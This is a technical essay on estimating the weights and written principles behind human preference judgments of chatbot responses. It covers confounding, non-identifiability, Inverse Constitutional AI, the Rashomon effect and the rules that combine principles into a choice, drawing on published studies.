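Features that sound like duplicates can sometimes be separated. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) jointly fitted five features, including the number of citations and the diversity of the sources cited, to researchers' choices in 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. All the variance inflation factors were below 2. An increase of one standard deviation in source diversity was associated with a 1.8 percentage point higher win rate, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5 point lower one.

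### Principles on which the responses never differ

If both responses score the same on a principle in every comparison, its weight always multiplies a difference of zero, so any value fits the data equally well. A regression that penalizes large weights will set this weight to exactly zero, which a reader may mistake for evidence that raters are indifferent to the principle.

The problem is milder when a principle varies only rarely. If a principle separates the responses by one unit in only 1% of 10,000 close comparisons, the standard error of its weight is about 0.2, ten times what it would be if the principle separated them by one unit in every comparison.

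Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that differ between paired responses, from its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which response wins. If every pair consists of two secular answers or two traditional ones, nobody can tell from the labels whether raters prefer secular values. Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a company can check them before paying for labels.

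Their sparse autoencoder learns its features from differences between embeddings, the lists of 1,536 numbers that represent each response's meaning. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs on which it is strong. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method discards descriptions whose verdicts do not correlate reliably with the feature. The regression for each feature $j$ then has this form:

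$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}.$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of the feature, $\beta_j$ is its coefficient, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, $\gamma$ is the coefficient for length, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much measurable preferences depend on the way developers produce responses. Raters for both were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differ in content, such as whether they discuss the environment or social justice. An analyst could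 study attitudes to refusal in PRISM and attitudes to environmental advice in Community Alignment, but would struggle to do the reverse.

On five of the datasets, the features' average AUC was 0.672, and a fine-tuned reward model's was 0.766. AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen comparison that response A won above a randomly chosen one that it lost, so guessing gives 0.5. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The 32 features leave out whatever else decided the choices in HH-RLHF.

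Movva and colleagues also compared the features with explanations that raters had written for 5,000 choices in Community Alignment. A judge model found a match among the four features active in the pair for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This difference shows that the features often pick out something raters noticed. It is weaker evidence about weights, because the judge model counted a feature as a match whether the rater mentioned its subject as a merit or a fault.

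Expressed preferences can conflict between datasets. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers a response's win rate by 14 percentage points, while in the Arena data, refusing lowers it. A company that mixes the two datasets trains its model on contradictory signals. The conflict may not mean that the two groups of raters have opposite values, since the datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses.

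### One feature at a time

The gap between the separate coefficients in the Movva study and joint weights depends on how strongly the features are correlated. If two standardised features have correlation $r$ and joint weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, a regression on the first feature alone gives it a coefficient of roughly $w_1 + r\,w_2$. With $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and $r = 0.6$, the first feature gets a coefficient of about 0.3, although it has no influence on the rater.

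For the same reason, separate effects cannot simply be added together. In the Arena data, a response loses 31 points for refusing and 21 for cautious, noncommittal framing. Many polite refusals presumably do both, so predicting a loss of 52 points for them would count much of the same dislike twice.

Movva and colleagues checked for some of this overlap. In each of five datasets, they fitted the ten strongest features together, and 47 of the 50 remained statistically significant, so few were just copies of the others. This result doesn't show how much the coefficients changed. They also found that, after controlling for refusal, Arena voters still preferred sexual content to responses that avoided it.

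They caution that "we cannot be sure if these features causally affect human preference", but add that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not it is causal. Developers therefore have good reason to use the coefficients as warnings about what a model might learn, but a claim about what raters value needs more evidence.

### Principles missing from the list

Fitting features together corrects only for the features on the list. Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 1 and detail a weight of −0.2, so the rater prefers the less detailed of two equally accurate responses. The analyst scores only detail. The table shows three comparisons, with margins the analyst worked out from many repeated choices.

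| Detail, A minus B | Accuracy, A minus B | Rater's margin | Margin predicted from detail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The least-squares weight on detail for these margins is $(1 \times 0.8 - 1 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.6)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.3$. A logistic regression on the choices themselves gives 0.29. Both estimates are positive, so the analyst concludes that the rater likes detail, when in fact the rater dislikes it.

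In least squares, a listed principle's fitted weight equals its true weight plus the missing principle's weight times a slope. The slope is how much the missing score typically rises when the listed score rises by 1. In the table the slope is 0.5, so the fitted weight is $-0.2 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. With more comparisons of the same kind, the error bars shrink, but the estimate converges on 0.3 rather than the true weight of $-0.2$. A low inflation factor doesn't rule out this error, because it is calculated only from the listed features.

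When the slope is zero, the missing principle distorts the estimated weights less. It acts like extra noise in the rater's choices, which shrinks the weights of the listed principles in a logistic regression by similar proportions, so their ratios are still roughly right.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added formatting and length to the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks models on Chatbot Arena. With formatting alone, the coefficient for Markdown lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from their association with longer answers. The coefficient for length hardly changed when formatting was added, falling from 0.267 to 0.249. This asymmetry follows from the rule above, since leaving out a feature distorts the other coefficients much more when that feature has a large weight.

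The models' scores had also included the effect of style. After the adjustment for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. LMSYS warns that the new coefficients may still include the effects of unmeasured features. For example, a worked explanation of the reasoning could make an answer both longer and better. In LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for a very positive tone fell from 0.042 to 0.029 after controlling for length and formatting, and nobody knows how much further it would fall if more features were included.

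Some influences on preferences, such as how long a response took to appear, are not in the text, so a judge model that reads only the two responses cannot score them. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* treats loading time as a confounding factor in its rankings, alongside length and formatting. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing language models, raises a similar concern about response speed.

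Asking raters what matters to them also leaves the list incomplete. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, whose 1,396 participants had rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety and creativity, before scoring responses from 1 to 100. Length was not one of the seven, yet among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation more length was associated with 5.6 more rating points, the largest association of the twelve text features in the study. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusal language with 2.1 fewer. Together, five features absent from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as seven text measures designed to match the survey's attributes.

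This is partly because those text measures are weak. Phrases expressing caution had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points), but they also had almost none with how safe participants thought a response was, so the 0.05 figure can't be read as a weight on safety.

Length poses the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. If raters want information and use length as a sign of it, controlling for length removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure. If they simply like long answers, controlling for length is correct. The same coefficients are compatible with both explanations, so adding every available feature to the regression is not a safe default.

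The list may also omit a condition that changes how much a principle matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the ideal level of conciseness is higher in a summary than in creative writing, so no single weight on conciseness describes both. In the PRISM data, each standard deviation of length was associated with an additional 1.7 rating points when the conversation was about a controversial topic. A single fitted weight averages over such differences, and the average depends on the mix of prompts.

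### When an association can support a causal claim

The claim that raters reward conciseness is about what they would choose if someone made a response more concise and changed nothing else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which an analyst can answer such questions from ordinary preference data. They adapt a framework from medical statistics, with the prompt and the two responses as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. Each rater has a potential choice for every pair they might have seen, but the data contain only their choices for the pairs they did see. Four conditions are together sufficient, though not necessary, for inferring the missing choices from other comparisons with the same features.

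Consistency requires the recorded label to be the choice that the rater would make when shown that pair. It fails if the choice depends on something that isn't recorded, such as which response loaded first, because the same two texts then have more than one potential choice.

Sufficiency requires the features to capture everything in the texts that affects the rater's evaluation. The HH-RLHF results above make it doubtful that 32 learned features capture all of this, and the PRISM results show that seven survey attributes do not.

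Overlap requires every combination of features to have some chance of appearing. It cannot hold for whole texts, because most pairs are shown only once, to one rater, so the analysis has to use features. Even with features, overlap can easily fail. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that complete answers are seldom succinct, and that questions about work rarely get informal replies. Overlap also fails in the tuxedo example, because sustainability is missing from answers to prompts where it is relevant. A correlation table for the features alone would not show this gap, because the missing combination involves the prompt.

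The last condition, no unmeasured confounding, requires that raters not see systematically different responses for reasons connected with their preferences. Sites such as Chatbot Arena violate this condition because visitors write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers.

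Suppose experts make up 20% of raters and give jargon a weight of 1, while everyone else gives it −1. If experts' questions produce 90% of the comparisons in which the responses differ in jargon, a pooled regression returns a weight of about 0.8, even though the average weight across raters is −0.6. Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't remove this bias, because it cancels only what raises or lowers both responses equally, and here the raters' weights differ.

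HH-RLHF has this kind of confounding because its raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and a noticeably different set for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective, and varied how often the prompt type matched the rater's objective. They gave each reward model the applicable objective as an input. When the two always matched, as in the original dataset, a standard reward model scored 64.1% on new matching pairs and 54.9% on mismatched ones. When prompt type and objective were unrelated, it scored 60.9% and 60.0%.

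They also trained a model to discard information about the prompt type. When 90% of the pairs matched, this raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 55.9% to 58.9%. When all of them matched, accuracy was 53.5%, slightly worse than the standard model's, so the method helped only when the training data contained some mismatched pairs. It also required knowing each rater's objective, which preference datasets seldom record. Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between prompt type and objective without that knowledge, but raters would then have to judge answers to questions they never had themselves.

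## Why the same preferences yield different lists of written principles

When a language model writes the principles, as in Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., ICLR 2025), two runs on the same comparisons can produce lists with little in common.

### How the algorithm works

The goal is a constitution $c$, with at most $n$ principles, that lets a judge model $M$ reproduce as many of the recorded choices as possible:

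$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |c|\le n.$$

$p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices the judge model makes after reading the constitution. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two match. The algorithm has five steps, and each could turn out differently in another run.

| Step | What happens | Why another run can differ |
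|---|---|---|
| Generate | A language model reads one comparison, with the chosen response marked, and proposes short principles that might explain the choice | The model's wording varies, and it depends on the prompt. One of the two standard prompts asks only for principles that pick out bad responses |
| Cluster | The k-means method groups principles with similar embeddings | K-means usually starts from random positions, and the analyst sets the number of groups |
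| Sample | The algorithm keeps one principle from each group | It draws that principle at random |
| Test | A judge model decides which response each principle favors in each comparison, or that the principle doesn't apply | The votes can change from run to run |
| Filter | The algorithm drops principles that don't help or that apply to under 10% of comparisons, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top $n$ | The analyst sets the cutoff and $n$, and a few changed votes can reorder close candidates |

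If clustering leaves 20 groups of four phrasings each, the random draw in the third step can alone send about a trillion different sets of principles to the test. Some phrasings are much worse than others. For example, when Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the algorithm in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, they got a principle about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They point out that later steps select principles but never rewrite them, so a poor draw can permanently exclude a better phrasing.

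The filter is also sensitive to wording. Findeis and colleagues tested some principles on all 648 comparisons in AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. The judge model applied "uses more formal language" to 6.8% of comparisons, and the principle predicted the choice in 56.8% of those. It applied "feels more casual and friendly" to 67.3%, and that principle predicted the choice in 43.8% of those. With the default settings, the first principle would fail for applying too rarely and the second for being wrong too often. The reversed phrasing, "feels less casual and friendly", would presumably be right about 56% of the time on two thirds of the data and would pass. These raters seem to lean slightly towards formality, but whether that appears in the constitution depends on how the language model phrased the principle.

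### Why several lists can share the top score

The algorithm scores each principle separately and never compares whole lists, so it doesn't maximize its objective. Five rewordings of one strong principle could fill all five places. An optional second round of clustering guards against this. Clifford and colleagues found that without such a guard, the ranking tends to pick near-duplicates.

Even a perfect search wouldn't produce a unique list. A list's score depends only on the choices the judge model makes with it, so any two lists that lead to the same choices have the same score. Replacing a principle with a paraphrase that the judge model treats identically doesn't change the score, and neither does adding a principle that never applies, if the list has room for one.

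Small datasets make ties very common. With 65 comparisons, agreement can take only 66 values, while 100 candidate principles can form about 75 million lists of five. On average, more than a million lists share each possible score. This doesn't prove a tie for first place, but replacing a principle in the best list with a synonym will usually produce one.

### What the experiments recovered

Findeis and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which current models have far surpassed, so their percentages reflect what was possible in 2024. Their first test used 30 comparisons built from three known principles, with ten each for preferring cats to dogs, one T-shirt color to another, and lemon to raspberry ice cream. Over six runs, GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced an average of 86.7% of the choices when given a constitution generated from those same 30 comparisons, and 37.8% when simply asked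 for the better output.

The best constitution reproduced 29 of the 30 choices and names cats, blue and lemon. The worst reproduced 22. It also names cats, but for the T-shirts it favors the response that "focuses on stability and confidence in clothing choice". The replies recommending a blue shirt probably tended to mention those qualities, so the language model wrote a principle about them instead of the color. Its ice cream principle is about mentioning a specific flavor, "lemon, raspberry", which favors neither flavor over the other.

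The paper describes the color principle as green over blue, but the labels almost certainly favored blue. A constitution with two principles favoring blue could hardly have reproduced 29 of the 30 choices if ten of them had favored green. An error like this would be much harder to spot in the parameters of a reward model.

A second synthetic dataset used principles that language models already follow: truthful over false, helpful over useless, and polite over rude. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced every choice without a constitution and 92.2% with one. When Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels, it reproduced none of the new choices without a constitution and 84.4% with one.

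They did the same with AlpacaEval. On the original labels, GPT-4o scored 68.5% on held-out comparisons with a constitution and 72.6% without, so the constitution did not help. On reversed labels, it scored 66.4% with a constitution and 26.9% without. A larger run on reversed labels, with 324 comparisons for training and 324 for testing, gave 61% with a constitution and 34% without.

The reversed results show that the constitutions contain information about the labels, but not that every principle in them does. Reversing GPT-4o's usual choice scored 72.3% on the smaller reversed set, better than the average constitution. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may lead the model to adopt an "opposite persona" that also decides comparisons the principles don't cover. If so, much of the accuracy comes from a general instruction to pick the worse response, and many different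 lists could convey that instruction.

One of the AlpacaEval principles also performed poorly on more data. The best constitution for the original labels begins with a preference for redundant information, based on 65 comparisons. In the test on all 648, a nearly identical principle applied to about 47 comparisons and was right in 44.7% of them, no better than guessing. That test used a weaker judge model, GPT-4o-mini, so the result doesn't refute the principle, but it doesn't support it either.

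In the PRISM experiment, Findeis and colleagues tried to explain differences between groups of people. Participants born in one region (Group A) had ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and those born in another (Group B) had ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The researchers took 30 comparisons that Mistral-7b won in Group A and 80 that Llama-2-7b lost in Group B.

| Choices to reproduce | With Group A's constitution | With Group B's constitution | With no constitution |
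|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 77.2% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Group B | 37.9% | 61.5% | 57.1% |

The best, median and worst constitutions for Group A all include a principle favoring concise responses. The best and worst constitutions for Group B share one identically worded principle, about mentioning advanced technology and knowledge. The algorithm therefore seems to find strong patterns consistently despite its randomness, but weaker ones only sometimes.

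Mistral-7b won every comparison in Group A's set, so any trait that consistently set its responses apart would explain even the strong pattern as well as concision does. Findeis and colleagues warn that malicious people could pick whichever explanation of a group's preferences supports a discriminatory claim.

The lists differ even more when there is less data. In one case, the data were 12 comparisons by a single Chatbot Arena user. GPT-4o reproduced all 12 choices when given a constitution about anachronisms, irrelevant comments on exercise and the word "plagiarism", and 11 when given one about clear explanations, puns and references to specific scenes or characters. With no constitution, it reproduced 10.

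The data rule out many lists. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the test and filter steps and kept principles at random, accuracy fell on all four datasets, for example from 86.7% to 51.7% on the one about cats, shirts and ice cream. The lists that pass the tests are a small fraction of those a language model could write, but there are still many.

### The Rashomon effect

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that "multiple constitutions may explain the data equally well" and cite the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many different models often predict a dataset about equally well (*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, 2001). The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a killing.

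In Breiman's example, retold in the lecture slides *two cultures*, a statistician wants the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and there are about 140,000 possible sets. Breiman found three sets whose errors were within 1% of each other, each giving a different equation. He concluded from such cases that two statisticians can both pass every standard check and still disagree about how nature produced the data (*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025).

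The Rashomon effect is looser than non-identifiability because it concerns models that fit a limited dataset about equally well. More data can sometimes separate them, but in practice this may not help much. Clifford and colleagues had two language models each write a constitution for PRISM, and the two lists differed in content but scored 65.7% and 66.0% on held-out comparisons. If the two lists' errors were unrelated, confirming a gap of 0.3 points would take about 200,000 comparisons. That would show which list predicts the raters' choices better, but not whether it describes their actual reasoning.

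Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar choices, either. Two lists with those scores could disagree on as many as 68% of comparisons if each were wrong only where the other was right. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of disagreement from cases in which models make the same prediction using different features. Lists of principles can differ in both ways, but only the first affects the choices they produce.

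### One preference in two vocabularies

No amount of data can distinguish two accounts that describe the same preference in different words. A single trait can have two opposite names. In the Chatbot Arena data, Findeis and colleagues found that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the choices it applied to, and "is more concise and structured" matched 42.9%. A positive weight on length and a negative weight on concision describe the same tendency. A constitution has no negative weights, so it has to use whichever wording matches most of the choices, which is why one of the standard prompts asks for bad traits.

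With two traits, the vocabularies can differ in less obvious ways. Suppose a rater's value for a response is 2(warm) + 1(brief). Now replace the two principles with "personable and succinct", scored as warm + brief, and "chatty", scored as warm − brief. The same value becomes

$$1.5(\text{warm}+\text{brief}) + 0.5(\text{warm}-\text{brief}) = 2(\text{warm}) + 1(\text{brief}).$$

The two accounts give every comparison the same margin:

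| Warm, A minus B | Brief, A minus B | 2(warm) + 1(brief) | Personable and succinct | Chatty | 1.5(first) + 0.5(second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The first account describes someone who values warmth twice as much as brevity, and the second describes someone who likes personable, succinct responses and has a mild taste for chattiness. If the noise scale were known, an ideal dataset would determine the weights within each vocabulary, but it would give no evidence for one vocabulary over the other.

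There are infinitely many such vocabularies. Let $s$ be the list of original scores and $w$ their weights. If an invertible matrix $M$ turns $s$ into new scores $t = Ms$, then the weights $u = (M^{-1})^{\top}w$ leave every value unchanged, because

$$u \cdot t = (M^{-1})^{\top}w \cdot Ms = w \cdot s.$$

One choice of $M$ combines the whole value, 2(warm) + 1(brief), into a single principle with weight 1 and gives the other principle weight 0. Any weighted sum can therefore become one principle, but its English wording would be vague, such as "prefer the better response".

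A specific change to a text still has the same effect on its value in both accounts. Making a response one point briefer without changing its warmth adds 1. In the second vocabulary, this is 1.5 for being more personable and succinct, minus 0.5 for being less chatty. But "all else equal" means something different in each account. In the second, raising "personable and succinct" by one point while holding "chatty" fixed means raising warmth and brevity by half a point each.

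### Paraphrases and repeated principles

The language model can also make weights non-identifiable by writing the same principle twice in different words. Suppose it lists both "warm" and "friendly", and the two always get the same score. The choices then determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 2 here, and any split of that sum fits equally well, as with "thorough" and "detailed" in the previous section.

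Including paraphrases of a principle can change which principle looks most important. A common regression penalty, which keeps the sum of the squared weights small, divides the weight evenly between identical principles. For example, with one phrasing of warmth, the weights are 2 for warmth and 1 for brevity. With two phrasings, all three principles get about 1. With three, each warmth principle gets about 0.67, so brevity has the largest weight even though the rater's preferences are the same.

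Adding a paraphrase of a principle can change the result of a majority vote, because every principle gets one vote. If response A is warmer and response B is briefer, a list with "warm" and "brief" produces a tie. Adding "friendly" makes A win two votes to one. This happens to match what this rater would choose when the differences in warmth and brevity are equal, since the rater gives warmth twice the weight. Adding a paraphrase of "brief" instead would make B win.

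Under a majority vote, repetition is the only way to give a principle extra weight, so removing duplicates can remove useful weighting. But the number of duplicates is a poor guide to how much weight a principle should have. The algorithm generates principles one comparison at a time, so a trait that differs within many pairs will produce many paraphrases even if raters care little about it.

Findeis and colleagues tested the effect of removing duplicates, with a judge model reading the list instead of a majority vote:

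| Dataset | Duplicates removed | Duplicates kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, shirts and ice cream | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite | 92.2% | 93.9% |
| The same, labels reversed | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | 66.4% | 70.0% |

The paper's text gives the first two differences in the opposite direction. Neither version supports a firm conclusion, because the standard deviation of accuracy across runs ranged from 3 to 17 points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repetition may help overcome a judge model's contrary preferences, which would fit the last row.

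### Later versions of the method

Henneking and Beger replaced the random draw with the principle closest to the center of each group, and changed the prompt to ask for more general principles. In a second version, they also grouped similar comparisons before generating principles. For one test, they rewrote responses to follow five known principles, then asked a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how closely each inferred list resembled the true one.

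| Method | Accuracy | Similarity to the true list |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 92% | 5.0 |
| First new version | 94% | 5.0 |
| Second new version | 93% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated principles | 62.5% | 2.2 |

The first new version predicted slightly better but got no closer to the true principles. The second did get closer, though it predicted slightly worse than the first. These differences are small for a test of 50 comparisons, and the similarity score is crude, since the true list scored only 5.8 against itself. On ordinary comparisons from HH-RLHF, all three versions scored between 60.5% and 60.8%. On UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different ratings, the second version raised accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2%.

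Choosing the central principle makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't reduce the number of lists that fit the data. Always picking the alphabetically first of the tied lists would also give the same answer every time.

Timothy Kostolansky's MIT thesis (2024), also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, independently developed a different method. The method groups the comparisons, then has a language model write principles for each group. On HH-RLHF, the groups reflected conversation topics rather than preferences. Average accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 68.3%, depending on the settings.

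Kostolansky also relabeled 10,000 comparisons, half according to a helpfulness principle and half according to a harmlessness principle. Nearly every group was an even mixture of the two. One reason was that both principles often favored the same response, so it was impossible to tell from the label which principle had produced it. Kostolansky notes in the thesis that two people with different principles can likewise prefer the same response, and leaves the problem to future work.

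In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have a language model play several personas who debate why one response was preferred to another. On average, the method predicted preferences about creative work better than earlier methods, and language models acting as judges preferred the resulting constitutions. Kingslin and colleagues describe the result as a more faithful preference structure, but neither finding shows that the raters used these principles. Collecting more competing explanations probably makes the ambiguity easier to see, but a debate between personas adds no information about what the raters were thinking.

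Asking people to inspect the principles may not settle the choice between lists either. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared constitutions from Inverse Constitutional AI with constitutions grounded in people's stated reasons. Participants' ratings of individual principles did not differ significantly between the two kinds on six of seven dimensions. Factuality was important when participants chose between whole constitutions, but it ranked tenth of the 20 principles when they rated each one separately.

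### Whether different wording does any harm

Differently worded lists, like different weights, don't affect predictions if they always lead to the same choices. But the wording matters when someone edits the list, and Findeis and colleagues present easy editing as an advantage of written principles. Suppose a company decides that its raters overvalue warmth and deletes the principle that seems responsible. The next table uses a comparison in which A scores two points higher than B on warmth and one point lower on brevity. Before the edit, every account gives A a margin of 3.

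| Original account | Deleted principle | A's margin afterwards | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(warm) + 1(brief) | Warm | −1 | B |
| 1(warm) + 1(friendly) + 1(brief) | Warm | 1 | A |
| 1.5(personable and succinct) + 0.5(chatty) | Chatty | 1.5 | A |

Only the first edit removes the preference for warmth. The paraphrase in the second account keeps half of it, and "personable and succinct" in the third still rewards warmth. The company would end up with three different preferences despite starting from the same one each time.

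Lists that agree on the original comparisons may also disagree on new ones. In the reversed truthfulness data, the best constitution includes both "provides inaccurate information" and "provides incorrect details about the US capital". The two principles agree on every factual comparison in that dataset because all of them use the same question. If a user asks for the capital of France, the first favors a false answer and the second doesn't apply. Similarly, the constitution that mentions stability and confidence would favor a reply that chose a green shirt over one that chose a blue shirt if the first reply called green a confident choice.

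Ordinary paraphrases can favor different replies too. "Warm" and "friendly" may get the same score in casual conversation, but a good reply to someone whose parent has just died is warm without being breezily friendly. Machine learning researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for equally accurate models that make conflicting predictions about the same case (*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, 2026). To find out whether two lists mean the same thing, an analyst has to look for comparisons on which they might disagree, because their agreement on the data that produced them is weak evidence.

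A list can be useful for auditing even if it isn't unique, because a reward model might learn a harmful principle whether or not any rater followed it. But Findeis and colleagues warn that a list without harmful principles doesn't show that the dataset is free of them. In three of their six AlpacaEval runs on the original labels, the constitution favored verbose or redundant responses, so an auditor who ran the algorithm once would have had an even chance of missing that preference.

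## How principles are applied and combined

Using a list of principles to choose between two responses takes two steps. Someone has to decide which response is better under each principle, then combine those judgments into one choice using a rule, such as a weighted sum, a majority vote or a fixed order of priority. People who report weights often leave out the rule, although the same weights can lead to different choices under different rules.

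### One set of verdicts, three results

Suppose a rater has four principles: accuracy (weight 0.35), helpfulness (0.30), conciseness (0.25) and friendliness (0.10). Response A is more accurate and friendlier. Response B is more helpful and more concise.

| Combination rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A gets 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, B gets 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 | B wins |
| Majority vote | Two principles favor each response | Tie |
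| Priority order | Accuracy has the largest weight and decides alone | A wins |

The 0.35 weight on accuracy has a different effect in each row. In the sum, other principles can outweigh accuracy if their weights total more than 0.35. In the priority order, only the weight's rank matters, so a weight of 0.90 would produce the same choices, and a majority vote does not use the weight at all.

An analyst who assumes the wrong rule can therefore fit every choice and still misdescribe the rater. Suppose the rater always picks the more accurate response, considers helpfulness only when accuracy is equal, and so on down the list. A weighted sum with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduces all these choices, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. The analyst would report that accuracy matters twice as much as helpfulness, but the rater would never give up any accuracy for helpfulness.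 Weights of 100, 10, 3 and 1 fit equally well, and an analyst who used them would report that accuracy matters ten times as much.

Measuring how much the two responses differ on each principle could reveal the mistake. If accuracy has a weight of 8 and helpfulness a weight of 4, a three-point gain in helpfulness outweighs a one-point loss in accuracy, but the rater would still choose the more accurate response. A judge model that answers only A, B or "not applicable" doesn't record the size of these differences.

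Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the word "weight" in yet another sense. They look at comparisons in which two principles favor different responses and count how often the rater sides with each principle. They then fit one number per principle so that

$$P(c \text{ wins over } c') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c-w_{c'})}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with principles as the competitors, so each weight is a rating, like a chess player's, rather than a multiplier on a score. A principle can get a high rating without influencing any rater's choices. If "formal" always favors the same response as "accurate", it wins the same conflicts and gets the same rating, even if the rater never noticed the tone.

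Equal weights in a sum don't guarantee equal influence, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out for judge models that return probabilities. Suppose meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.05 to 0.95, while meeting another raises its score from 0.40 to 0.60. With equal weights, meeting the first adds 4.5 times as much to the total as meeting the second.

### Testing the rule separately from the list

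Clifford and colleagues split the reconstruction of preferences into three roles. A discoverer writes the principles. An annotator decides whether each principle applies to a given comparison and, if so, which response it favors. An executor turns those judgments into a choice. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a judge model that reads the whole list of principles, so nobody can see how it settles conflicts between them.

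The researchers kept the principles fixed and changed the executor, using AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They ran the procedure with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. For each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, they built a list of 30 principles, each time adding the one that most improved a majority vote on the training comparisons. The priority rule followed whichever applicable principle had been most accurate in training. They also trained a decision tree and LightGBM on the verdicts. LightGBM adds up the outputs of many small trees.

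The table gives average results on held-out comparisons, first for principles from the original algorithm and then for principles from ICAI+, a refined version.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Agreement with judge model, original | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge model, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 64.5% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 73.4% | 64.6% | 78.4% |
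| Priority order | 60.1% | 71.0% | 62.5% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 67.3% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge model and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of comparisons. Each comparison has only two possible answers, so exactly one of the two methods was right whenever they disagreed. Their overall accuracies imply that the judge model alone was right on 15.2% of all comparisons, and the majority vote alone on 11.4%. The judge model's 3.8-point advantage in accuracy is therefore much smaller than the share of comparisons on which the two methods disagreed.

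Some of the majority vote's shortfall is overfitting. Its accuracy fell from 69.5% on the training comparisons to 60.7% on new ones, while the judge model's fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. One would expect this difference when the selection procedure picks principles to suit a majority vote on the training data.

ICAI+ changes the discoverer so that it tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training comparisons and drops those that rarely apply or are seldom right. If a principle is only slightly better than guessing, a language model rewrites it using examples of its successes and failures. In the 18 set-ups, the average original principle applied to about 17% of held-out comparisons and the average ICAI+ principle to about 50%, which raised the number of votes on a typical comparison from about five to about fifteen.

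The refined principles nearly closed the accuracy gap, but the judge model and the majority vote still disagreed on 21.6% of comparisons, and each was right in about half of those. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either rule as a description of the raters, so the combination rule is underdetermined in the same way as the weights. Chatbots trained with the two rules would still differ noticeably.

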